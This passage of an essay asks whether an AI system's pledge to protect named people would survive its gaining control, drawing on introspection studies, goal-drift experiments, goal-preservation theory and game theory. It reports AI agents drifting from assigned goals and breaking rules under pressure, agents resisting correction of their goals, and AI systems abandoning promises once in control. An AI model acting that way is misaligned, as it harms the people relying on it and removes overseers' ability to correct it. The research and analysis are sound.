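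In an encouraging early experiment, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own replies to hypothetical prompts, for example whether the answer would be an even number or would favour gaining wealth. Untrained models did poorly. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether the models were using self-knowledge or only what was in the training data, they trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B still beat GPT-4o by 17% at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

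Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on ordinary text to get a pattern representing "all caps". He added this pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at the right place and strength. They could do this before the pattern had affected any of their words, so they could not have guessed the concept from their own output.

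Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on Jarvis's retraction. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's response and asked about it, and Claude said the word was an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into Claude's earlier internal activity, Claude accepted the word as its own. Its answer evidently depended on some trace of what it had been about to say. "I didn't mean that" can therefore have a real basis in principle, but the experiment involved only a single word from the previous turn, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

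A pledge concerns conduct across many situations over years, and the newest results on how well models predict their own conduct across situations are discouraging. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested twelve model configurations from six laboratories on nine sets of behaviour, including giving in to pressure, lying and misusing tools. The researchers measured how often each model misbehaved in each kind of situation, asked it to predict those rates, and correlated the two. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 no relation.

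| What supplied the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record elsewhere | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
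| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model therefore did no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. However, on harmful behaviours, its estimates for itself from a description were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than its estimates for a generic agent. Larger models did not do detectably better, though the margin of error allows for a small improvement. The tests also used public benchmarks, and some models may have behaved well because they recognised them. Even so, "I would never harm you" seems to be mainly a flattering description of AI assistants in general.

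Blandfort and Pawar suggest why the earlier experiments looked better. A model can compute its answer to one prompt on the spot and then describe it. But it can't read off how often it would betray someone across a thousand situations from any single computation, because that depends on how its weights would respond if all those situations arose. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that people have watched themselves behave for years, while a model's training text contains little about how that particular model behaves, and later training gives it little reason to learn this.

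### Preferences over people

Instead of asking a model to describe itself, researchers can give it choices and see whether they form a pattern. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. Each question offered two outcomes and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and the researchers asked it in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ²*, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* was

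P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ²*(*x*) + *σ²*(*y*)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have equal means, the probability of preferring either one is one half, and a wider gap between the means brings the probability of preferring the higher one closer to certainty. If a model answered at random, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. Utilities predicted the choices of larger models well, and the largest models almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

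Mazeika and colleagues also asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* for each group of people. They calculated the exchange rate between two groups by finding the numbers of lives at which the two curves have the same value. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life came out equal to roughly ten American lives.

That rate shows which lives GPT-4o prefers but not how strongly, so it may be less alarming than it sounds. If the two curves are equally steep, the rate means that GPT-4o prefers one Japanese life to one American life by as much as it prefers ten American lives to one. A model that barely prefers ten lives to one would produce the same rate with only a slight preference for Japanese lives.

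To check whether superficial changes affected the utilities, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options and placed the question inside long software logs. The rankings stayed much the same for GPT-4o and its smaller version. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied the setting in which the model was supposedly working, and found larger changes. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings were least stable for human life and the model's own preservation. When the setting was a school, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the setting was a video blog, and for none in any other setting.

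Both findings can be correct. A ranking of hundreds of outcomes will look stable as long as the model keeps preferring $500,000 to an asteroid strike, even if its close decisions between people change. A pledge to particular people depends on those close decisions. A ten-to-one preference for Anna over a stranger would remain after a shift by a factor of 2.47, but a three-to-two preference could become a preference for the stranger.

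### From answers to choices

A model loses nothing by choosing "A", so these preferences are still a kind of talk. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked sixteen values in the abstract with the values their choices favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. The agreement depended heavily on which answers were allowed. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because weak preferences then dropped out. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to zero or below for many models, because they so often declined to choose. This gives a listener a reason to let an agent say that it has no preference between the named people and others, since forcing it to pick may make it appear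 to have a loyalty it doesn't have.

They also reminded models of their stated values before presenting the dilemmas. This rarely brought the models' choices into line with those values, and Claude models became less consistent. Reminding an agent of its old promise may therefore help less than one would hope.

The dilemmas are still hypothetical, whereas *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes twenty models from ten providers carry out the tasks they choose, and in one part gives them "free time" with working tools. The models had similar preferences over questions and jobs, which fits the finding that their self-descriptions are generic. Preferring one task to another is very different from protecting a person, but the same method would work for testing protection. A tester could give an agent a limited amount of computing time and let it discover, in the middle of a paid job, that someone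 was emptying Anna's bank account. Its choice whether to use that time to warn her would be better evidence than another promise, particularly if it chose the same way in other settings and without being told that Anna matters. Testers could also use games in which models can make and break promises as a further check.

### What a passed test is worth

If an agent gives the same pledge however people word the question, returns to it after arguing the other side, and gives up something it values to protect the named people without being told to in the system prompt, the pledge reflects something stable in the agent now. That would make it much more credible than anything Grok or Jarvis said, although the agent might still be following a strategy.

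Even if tests showed that something stable produced the pledge, they would not show that it will last. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models learned to predict some of it. But the training also changed how they behaved, so each model's account of itself partly described the model it had been before. An agent that passes every test today may still repeat its pledge after years of further training on its way to control, but the pledge may then accurately describe only an earlier version of the agent.

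## Estimating whether the goals behind the promise will last

Suppose the pledge does come from a real disposition to protect the named people. Years may pass before the agent has control, and in that time it will learn a great deal and may become able to alter itself. According to a well-known argument, such an agent would try to preserve its goals. The argument is fairly strong for some goals, but not every pledge rests on such a goal, and goals can also change for reasons the argument does not cover.

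### Why an agent would guard its goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the same tendency goal-content integrity and explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Similarly, a mother offered a pill that would end her love for her son and leave her perfectly content would refuse it, because she still loves him when she makes the choice.

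Suppose an agent's final goal is to protect Anna Novak and her daughter, but it could rewrite itself to care only about growing orchids. By its present values, the future in which it keeps its goal is worth 10, and the future in which it grows orchids and neglects Anna is worth 2. The rewritten agent would rate the orchid future at 12. The agent decides by its present values, so it ignores the 12, compares 10 with 2, and keeps its goal.

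*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three agent designs, which would treat the orchid offer differently.

| Design | How the agent judges the change | Keep | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have afterwards | 10 | 12 | It changes |
| Ignorant | By its present goals, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 10 | 10 | It is indifferent |
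| Realistic | By its present goals, allowing for how the changed agent will act | 10 | 2 | It refuses |

Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command would set its utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic program types the command and stops trying to win. A realistic one predicts that it would then play worse, and it leaves the bug alone because its current goal is to win.

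A realistic agent at time *t* values an action at

*Q* = E[ *u*ₜ(*h*ₜ) + *γu*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₁) + *γ*²*u*ₜ(*h*ₜ₊₂) + … ]

Here *h* is the history of events up to each step, *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. The utility function keeps the subscript *t* in every term, so the agent judges even the distant future by its present goals. The average covers futures in which later, perhaps altered, versions of the agent choose the actions.

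Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing the best actions by this measure, every later version of it will also choose actions that are best by the original utility function. At each step of the proof, switching to a version that would act worse in some situation that might arise has a lower value than staying the same, so an agent that is choosing well will not switch. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will leave its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction, so their result also covers an agent that breaks ties at random.

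The theorem supports weaker conclusions about real systems than it may seem to. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original goals, because the definition measures them by those goals. A language model has no utility function written down, and nobody has shown that it would judge changes to itself by the goals it already has. The proof also covers only changes the agent makes to itself, not those its makers or anyone else might impose.

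Even where the theorem applies, it is not entirely good news for Anna. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers specify the wrong goal and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. An agent with the goal of keeping Anna safe would therefore resist correction even if "safe" turned out to include the people-zoo.

### What this means for an instrumental pledge

Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals. An intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, to achieve its final goals. If the agent protects Anna only because her friends run the data centre it depends on, then by this argument it will stop protecting her when it no longer needs them.

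An agent can break its promise without any change in its final goals. Bostrom imagines a system that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi and cooperates with people while that helps. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would yield more decimals, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". The people it had been helping might think it had turned against them, though its goal would be the same as before.

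Evidence that an agent's goals are stable should therefore reassure Anna only if protecting her is one of its final goals. If it isn't, stability makes it more certain that the agent will stop protecting her. Some agents might instead have keeping their word as a final goal, which would protect the pledge indirectly for as long as the agent considered it binding.

Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent might change its final goals. It might make honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will deal with it. It might also delete part of its utility function if that part takes too much storage or computation for how seldom it would affect a decision. Two names take almost no space, but checking every plan for its effect on two people out of several billion could take a lot of computation. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a desperate system may trade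 away some of its goals to save the rest. A very poor one might accept payment to promote a company's products, and one defeated in war would rather have its goals partly altered than be destroyed. An agent that hasn't yet gained control could be in a similar position, and might give up its goal of protecting Anna to keep something it values more.

An agent's goals can also change in Anna's favour. Bostrom notes that people who decide to have a child may not yet value the child, or even like children, but expect to love it for its own sake later. A brother who took in his sister's children to impress the relatives could also become fond of them. People change like this often enough, but it would be rash to expect it of an agent whose mind works differently.

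### How goals change against the agent's wishes

An agent that wants to keep a goal also needs the power and knowledge to keep it. Before it has control, its makers can retrain it for reasons unrelated to Anna, such as making it better at accounting. They may not know about the pledge, and the training could weaken whatever produced the pledge without anyone noticing.

Building a successor carries a similar risk. An agent that doesn't understand how its own goals are stored can't be sure of copying them into a system with a different design. It might write "protect Anna Novak" in the new system's instructions, but an instruction would be a poor substitute for whatever made the old system protect her.

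Reflection may change goals too. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) observes that people seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AI systems do the same, new experiences could occasionally change what they value. An agent's goals can also conflict. An agent that wants to protect Anna and to treat everyone fairly will eventually meet a case where it can't do both. It could live with the conflict, as most parents do, or decide after long thought that favouring her was a prejudice it should drop.

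*AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could preserve values for millions of years. Digital error correction can keep a stored copy exact. An institution could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state, or restore an unchanged copy to judge hard cases. It could also take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different experiences, which would cancel out random drift. As a last resort, it could forbid the kinds of philosophical inquiry that might change its values.

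These claims are about what would be feasible for someone willing to invest in it, and they assume that people have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. Anna would have another problem if the tested copy was saved before the agent made its pledge, because resetting the agent to that copy would erase the pledge.

### When the old concepts no longer fit

An agent can keep its goal word for word and still lose track of what the words refer to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and which understands temperature as the motion of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new picture of the world may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the goal no longer determines which states of the world are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where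 an ontology is an agent's account of what exists.

De Blanc proposes translating the new states into the old ones. Let *U* be the utility function over the old states, and let *φ* map each new state to the old states it most resembles, with a probability for each. The agent can then score a new state by translating it with *φ* and applying *U*. To find *φ*, de Blanc looks for translations in both directions that make the two models' predictions about the results of actions and what the agent will sense match as closely as possible.

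He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell when it is at either end, but the places in between look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The translation matched each old end with the corresponding new one and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other place got 0, as most of us would expect.

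The translation works well in the corridor example because the agent's goal was about one end of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle. The translation preserves a goal about something the agent can clearly identify but blurs a goal about something in between.

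"Anna is alive and well" is easy to apply while everyone has one body and one stream of memories. In a world with brain scans and simulations, Anna would seem half alive and half dead in some states, and an agent that scored those states at 0.5 might settle for one if it were easy enough to bring about. The rule about copies in Maria's pledge prevents one such case, but nobody can list them all in advance. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for simple models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones.

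### Measuring drift in language-model agents

Researchers have measured how well language-model agents stick to a goal during a long task, though nobody has followed an AI system's goals for twenty years. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage investments for an invented firm called Apex Capital. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Later messages pushed the agent towards maximising profit instead, through news of rivals doing well and emails from unhappy colleagues, but never directly ordered it to change goals.

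The drift score measured how much the pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. When the prompt just stated the goal, every model drifted within thirty rounds of trading. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

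Another version of the experiment more closely resembles keeping a pledge over time. The agent first had to pursue profit as a means to cutting emissions, then return to its real goal. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after sixteen rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 rounds. Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Such failures to act are especially dangerous for a pledge of protection, because an agent that would never attack Anna could still fail to step in when somebody else did.

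To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single repeated word fragment of the same length, and drift mostly fell. They then replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, and the more of these the agent had seen, the more it drifted. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour rather than losing track of instructions far back in the context. They call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

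When asked at the end what goal they were pursuing, the models that had drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong one. Blandfort and Pawar found that models are poor at predicting their conduct across many situations, but asking an agent now and then what it is trying to do may reveal drift that it isn't hiding.

More recent models do much better under the same pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over thirty rounds. The models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction. Others recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal, and after a longer run with a switch of goals, only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably. An AI system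 that takes over its predecessor's files and unfinished work would be in a somewhat similar position, and might continue any neglect it found there.

In a further test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through, without announcing it. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. Businesses will usually prefer a model that switches, but such a model could be worse for Anna. If her protection is only a line in the prompt, the most obedient model will stop protecting her as soon as someone deletes that line.

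*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that how far an agent drifts from a rule depends on which value it is being pressed to give up. Three coding agents each worked through twelve programming tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed a rule that put speed first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, the agents hardly drifted. Grok Code Fast 1, unlike the other two, gave up privacy in response to comments claiming that this made the data more useful.

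Saebo and colleagues tested only values related to safety. If the same pattern holds for fairness, a pledge to put two people ahead of everyone else would be relatively weak, and anyone who wanted an agent to abandon Anna could tell it, perhaps truthfully, that other people needed help more. Menon and colleagues built a similar conflict into a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first while critically ill ones died waiting. They found that the effect of taking over another agent's record depended heavily on the setting, though they treat their results as preliminary because each experiment had only five runs.

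An agent can lose a goal, or it can keep the goal but lose track of whom or what it concerns. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls the first failure commitment drift, in which the intention is missing from the agent's later contexts. In binding drift, the intention and the things it concerns are both still there, but the agent no longer connects them. An agent with binding drift might go on protecting "Anna" but send the money to the wrong Anna Novak. Repeating the goal to the agent could fix commitment drift but would do little for binding drift.

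In all these experiments, researchers gave agents a goal in a prompt and watched them for the length of a task. Goals from training may be more stable, and Arike and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes act to prevent changes to their values without being told to. The experiments show ways a pledge could fail, but they don't give a yearly failure rate.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

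Even without a measured rate of loss, we can work out how much a goal's chance of surviving depends on that rate. If a goal has a probability *p* of being lost in any year, and nothing restores it afterwards, the chance that it survives *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
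| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

If the agent has a 5% chance of losing the goal each year, the goal has only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. Similarly, if each successor has a 95% chance of inheriting the goal from the system before it, the goal has about a 60% chance of reaching the tenth successor.

We will seldom know the yearly risk that the goals will change, and averaging the possible rates understates the chance that the goals will last. Suppose someone thinks 1% and 10% a year are equally likely. The goals have an 82% chance of lasting twenty years at the lower rate and a 12% chance at the higher one, which average to 47%. Using the average rate of 5.5% would give only 32%.

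The risk probably won't be steady either. It should be highest while companies are still retraining and replacing the agent, and lower once the agent can guard its own goals. If the risk is 10% in each of the first five years and 0.1% a year after that, the goal has a 58% chance of lasting twenty years and a 56% chance of lasting fifty. With these invented figures, nearly all the danger comes before the agent has control, so people who want the pledge to last should worry most about the next few rounds of training.

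### The Russian nobleman

People also make promises that they fear they will stop believing in. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind and begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his corrupted later self.

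Suppose he loses his ideals in middle age and asks for her consent. Normally he could cancel her promise, because she made it to him. But Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that he can't release her. She made the promise to the young man she married, and it may seem to her that this young man no longer exists.

A simpler explanation might be that people sometimes ask us to ignore what they say later. A smoker can make a friend promise to withhold cigarettes however much he begs, and the friend can refuse him without supposing that the smoker has become someone else. Parfit answers that craving impairs the smoker's judgement, while the older Russian's judgement is sound. We usually think that a person of sound mind can release someone from a promise made to them, so Parfit thinks that if the Russian's wife is still bound, she must owe her promise to his earlier self.

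Many people will side with the husband. He is still the same man after his politics change, and he may have good reasons for the change, for example if the neighbouring estates went to ruin after a similar gift. On this view, he can release his wife from her promise, but he is also still bound by any promise he made when he was young.

Talk of earlier and later selves has the opposite effect on his own promises. If the older man is a different person, his wife's promise to the young man still stands, but the older man has never promised the peasants anything. An AI system could likewise excuse itself from a pledge by saying that an earlier version made it. One could also hold that an obligation weakens gradually as a person becomes less like the one who took it on. The pledge would then lose its force along with the goals behind it, so Anna would have no particular day on which to object.

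The young man expected that his later self might not care about any obligation, so he made the decision depend partly on his wife's consent, but an agent in control would not need anyone's consent.

### Promises made at the age of four

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare an AI system's early promises to a small child's. They say most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made when they were four. A weak AI might sincerely promise to be good to people, but Yudkowsky and Soares think we should regard it as a different person from the far more intelligent system it becomes. They advise caution with the analogy, but conclude from it that the later agent will decide whether the promise binds it, with much more knowledge and a better grasp of the arguments.

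The comparison with a child's promise fits best when the AI system will change enormously. Four-year-olds promise to marry their mothers, and nobody holds them to it, because they don't know what marriage involves. An AI system is in a similar position when it promises to protect someone from dangers it can't yet imagine, using powers it doesn't yet have. The gap between that system and a superintelligence could be much wider than the gap between a child and an adult.

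The comparison with a four-year-old's promise fits less well on understanding, because GPT-6.1 Sol seldom promised the impossible in Tang and colleagues' test, and a four-year-old couldn't do as well. A better comparison for such a system might be a medical student who borrows money for her training at twenty-two. At fifty she knows far more about medicine and money, but she still owes whatever she hasn't repaid. Her lender also gave her money in return for her promise, whereas nobody gives a four-year-old an estate in return for one. If people let an AI system gain power because it had promised to protect them, they, like the lender, would have given something in return for the promise.

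The nobleman's case differs from the child's in another way. We excuse the adult because she now knows better than she did at four, but the young nobleman feared that his judgment would get worse. An AI system that abandons its pledge after years of learning might be like either of them, and people who understand less than it does would struggle to tell which.

These differences affect what the later agent owes, but an agent may owe a great deal without being motivated to do it. A woman who promised at four to look after her baby brother may still be doing so at forty. She has probably forgotten the promise and looks after him because she loves him. The comparison with childhood is therefore a reason to doubt the promise, but it is little evidence of whether the affection behind it will last.

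Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the goals behind such a promise will last. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people and this way of talking still largely governs what they do. But they expect such deals to fail "under superintelligent load", because the training would have produced only a rough imitation of human honour. No experiment can test that prediction yet. If they are right, the later agent would protect the people named in the promise only if it had some other reason to.

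## Asking what reason the pledger will have to keep it

A brother who has stopped caring about the children may still look after them if he would lose more by breaking his promise than by keeping it. The same could be true of an agent that no longer cares about the people it pledged to protect. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help us work out when such an agent would have enough reason to keep its word.

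### A game in two steps

Suppose an AI system has pledged to protect Anna Novak and her daughter, and Anna decides whether to give it control. If she does, the system then either keeps its pledge or breaks it. The table shows made-up payoffs for a system that cares only about its own resources.

| Outcome | Anna gets | The system gets |
|---|---|---|
| Anna refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Anna grants control and the system keeps its pledge | 5 | 9 |
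| Anna grants control and the system breaks its pledge | −10 | 10 |

We can solve such a game by starting at the end. Once the system has control, it gets 9 for keeping the pledge and 10 for breaking it, so it breaks the pledge. Anna can foresee this, so she expects −10 if she trusts the system and 0 if she refuses, and she refuses. Both end up with nothing, though both would have preferred that she trust the system and it keep its word. This is the commitment problem that led the sister to leave her money with a bank.

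Making the promise doesn't give the system a reason to keep it, because it changes none of the payoffs in the table. The system's large gain from the deal doesn't either, since the system will already have control when it decides whether to keep its side. Something would have to make up the difference between the 9 it gets by keeping the pledge and the 10 it gets by breaking it.

Anna probably won't hold the switch in real life. A company might hand over control without asking her, or the system might take it. She would then lose the chance to refuse, but the system would still be choosing between 9 and 10.

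### When words carry information

Anna may not know the system's real payoffs. Some systems might care about her enough to prefer keeping the pledge, and she would gladly give control to one of those. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects two common views among economists about whether words could help her. One is that communication generally leads to efficient results, and the other is that talk is never credible because it is cheap.

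How much a speaker's words can tell a listener depends on how far the two want the same thing. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, the speaker can reveal everything it knows if both sides would choose the same action in every situation, but its words carry no information if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that between these extremes, the speaker reports only a range that contains the truth, and the listener can learn more when their preferences are more alike.

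For example, suppose a system's reliability is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Anna wants to give it that many points of control, and it wants 10 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If Anna believed exact reports, a system at 50 would claim to be at 60, so she can't rely on them. But the system can honestly say whether it is above or below 30. Anna then gives it 65 or 15 points, the middle of the range it names. A system at 30 would like 40 points, which is halfway between those two amounts, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. Systems below 30 do better with the low answer, and systems above 30 do better with the high one. If the system wanted 25 or more extra points, Anna couldn't rely on even this rough report and would learn nothing from it.

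A system that wants full control, no matter how unreliable it is, has even less in common with Anna. If saying "I'll protect you" gets it more control than silence does, every such system will say it, whether reliable or not. With this pooling, Anna should believe exactly what she believed before the system spoke.

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1990 that a promise can be uninformative even when the speaker would be glad to keep it. In his example, two players each choose between joining a venture and playing safe. If both join, each gets 9, and if both play safe, each gets 7. A player who joins alone gets 0, while the other gets 8. Each would join if sure the other would. But a player who intends to play safe also wants the other to join, because that raises his payoff from 7 to 8, so he too will say "I'll join."

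When two people meet in a narrow corridor, one who means to step left gains nothing by announcing "right", so the other has reason to believe the announcement. A listener can test an agent's pledge the same way, by asking whether an agent that planned to break it would still want people to believe it. The agent would want that if the pledge could help it gain control.

### How a shift in power spoils a deal

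Anna and the system would both gain from a deal that lasts, but they may not be able to reach one. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why states facing the same problem sometimes go to war instead.

Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 100. If they fought today, A would win 70% of the time and each side would lose 10 from the war itself, so A can expect 60 from fighting. In ten years the odds will be reversed, so B could then expect 60 from fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves A with at most 40. B would promise today to let A keep 60 forever, because B can expect only 20 from a war now. But in ten years B will have no reason to keep that promise. If A cares mainly about who holds the territory in the long run, it will attack now, even though neither side wanted a war.

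A attacks because the coming shift of 40 points is larger than the 20 points the two sides would together lose in a war. Robert Powell stressed in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of breakdown. When an agent goes from being easy to switch off to being in control, the shift is about as large as it can be. For people, the equivalent of attacking now is to refuse the agent control or shut it down.

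If power shifted by only 4 points a year, attacking would never be worth it for A, but after ten years A would be just as weak. People might similarly give an AI system control in small steps, none alarming enough to make them stop. Anna would then depend on the system's pledge even though nobody had decided to trust it.

### Why people keep promises they could break

Many promises survive without a contract because the two sides expect to deal with each other again. Suppose the brother could gain *c* this year by spending the children's school fees on a car. If he did, his relatives would stop helping him, and their help is worth *b* to him every year. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he gives to next year compared with this one. By keeping his promise he preserves future help worth

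*δb* + *δ*²*b* + *δ*³*b* + … = *δb* / (1 − *δ*)

so he has reason to keep it if

*c* ≤ *δb* / (1 − *δ*)

If *c* is 10 and *b* is 2, a brother with a *δ* of 0.9 compares 10 with 18 and pays the school fees. A less patient brother with a *δ* of 0.8 compares 10 with 8 and buys the car. The chance that the relationship will end also lowers *δ*, because help that may never come is worth less to him now.

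A known last round undermines cooperation even more. If two sides know they will deal exactly ten times, neither can punish a betrayal in the tenth round, so both have reason to cheat then. Good behaviour in the ninth round therefore earns nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real relationships seldom have such a clear end, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the If Anyone Builds It website that one side can create one by becoming strong enough to betray the other without fear of retaliation.

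An agent in control has reached that point. It can take whatever Anna has to offer, so *b* falls to zero, and the right-hand side of the condition falls to zero with it, whatever the value of *δ*. Patience is no help here, since an agent that expects to live for a billion years still gains nothing in any of them by being good to her. The pledge can survive only if the agent places some value *v* on keeping it, apart from any later reward:

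*c* ≤ *v* + *δb* / (1 − *δ*)

With *b* at zero, *v* must be at least *c*. The agent might value Anna herself, or it might value keeping its word.

What the agent gives up by keeping its pledge, *c*, will also change from year to year, and *v* has to exceed *c* even in the worst year. An agent with a *v* of 5 will keep the pledge for decades while *c* is 1, then abandon Anna in the one year when saving her would raise *c* to 50, which is likely to be the year she most needs protection.

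### Honour and practical reasons

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system would lack both kinds of reason. They think it won't have human-style honour, which would remove an obvious source of *v*. They also see no practical reason for a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) to keep a deal, which amounts to saying *b* will be zero.

Their claim about practical reasons follows almost directly from the model if the agent really is in control and people have nothing it wants. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that people can't tell a system that will keep the deal from one that won't, so they would treat both alike and give neither an incentive to keep the deal.

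The claim about honour needs more argument. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the standard explanation of why people keep promises even when the other side can do nothing more for them. A reputation for honesty brings benefits over many deals, but they come late, and natural selection had trouble finding genes that would make people honest only when their reputation was at stake. A general dislike of lying and cheating evolved more easily. Someone who keeps a promise to a person who has since died is acting on this crude shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI training will happen to find the same shortcut, since a capable system could get the benefits of a good reputation by calculating when it needs one.

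The obvious objection is that a language model doesn't have to evolve honour for itself. Its training text is full of people who keep promises to their own disadvantage and neighbours who despise those who don't. The text also includes promises to the weak and the dying, who cannot enforce them. A model that learns to act like the people in the text may learn this norm too, much as a child can learn table manners without knowing what they are for. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly suggests that training on human data might leave AI systems with roughly as much concern for people in general as people would feel for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses.

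Yudkowsky and Soares expect a norm of keeping promises to fail in a superintelligence. Even if developers trained a system on examples of kept deals and the resulting preference lasted, they think it would only distantly resemble real promise-keeping. They compare it to people's taste for ice cream, which comes from an appetite that evolved because it once helped people have children. A powerful system with a similarly distorted taste for kept promises might fill warehouses with tiny computers that make each other trivial promises and keep them.

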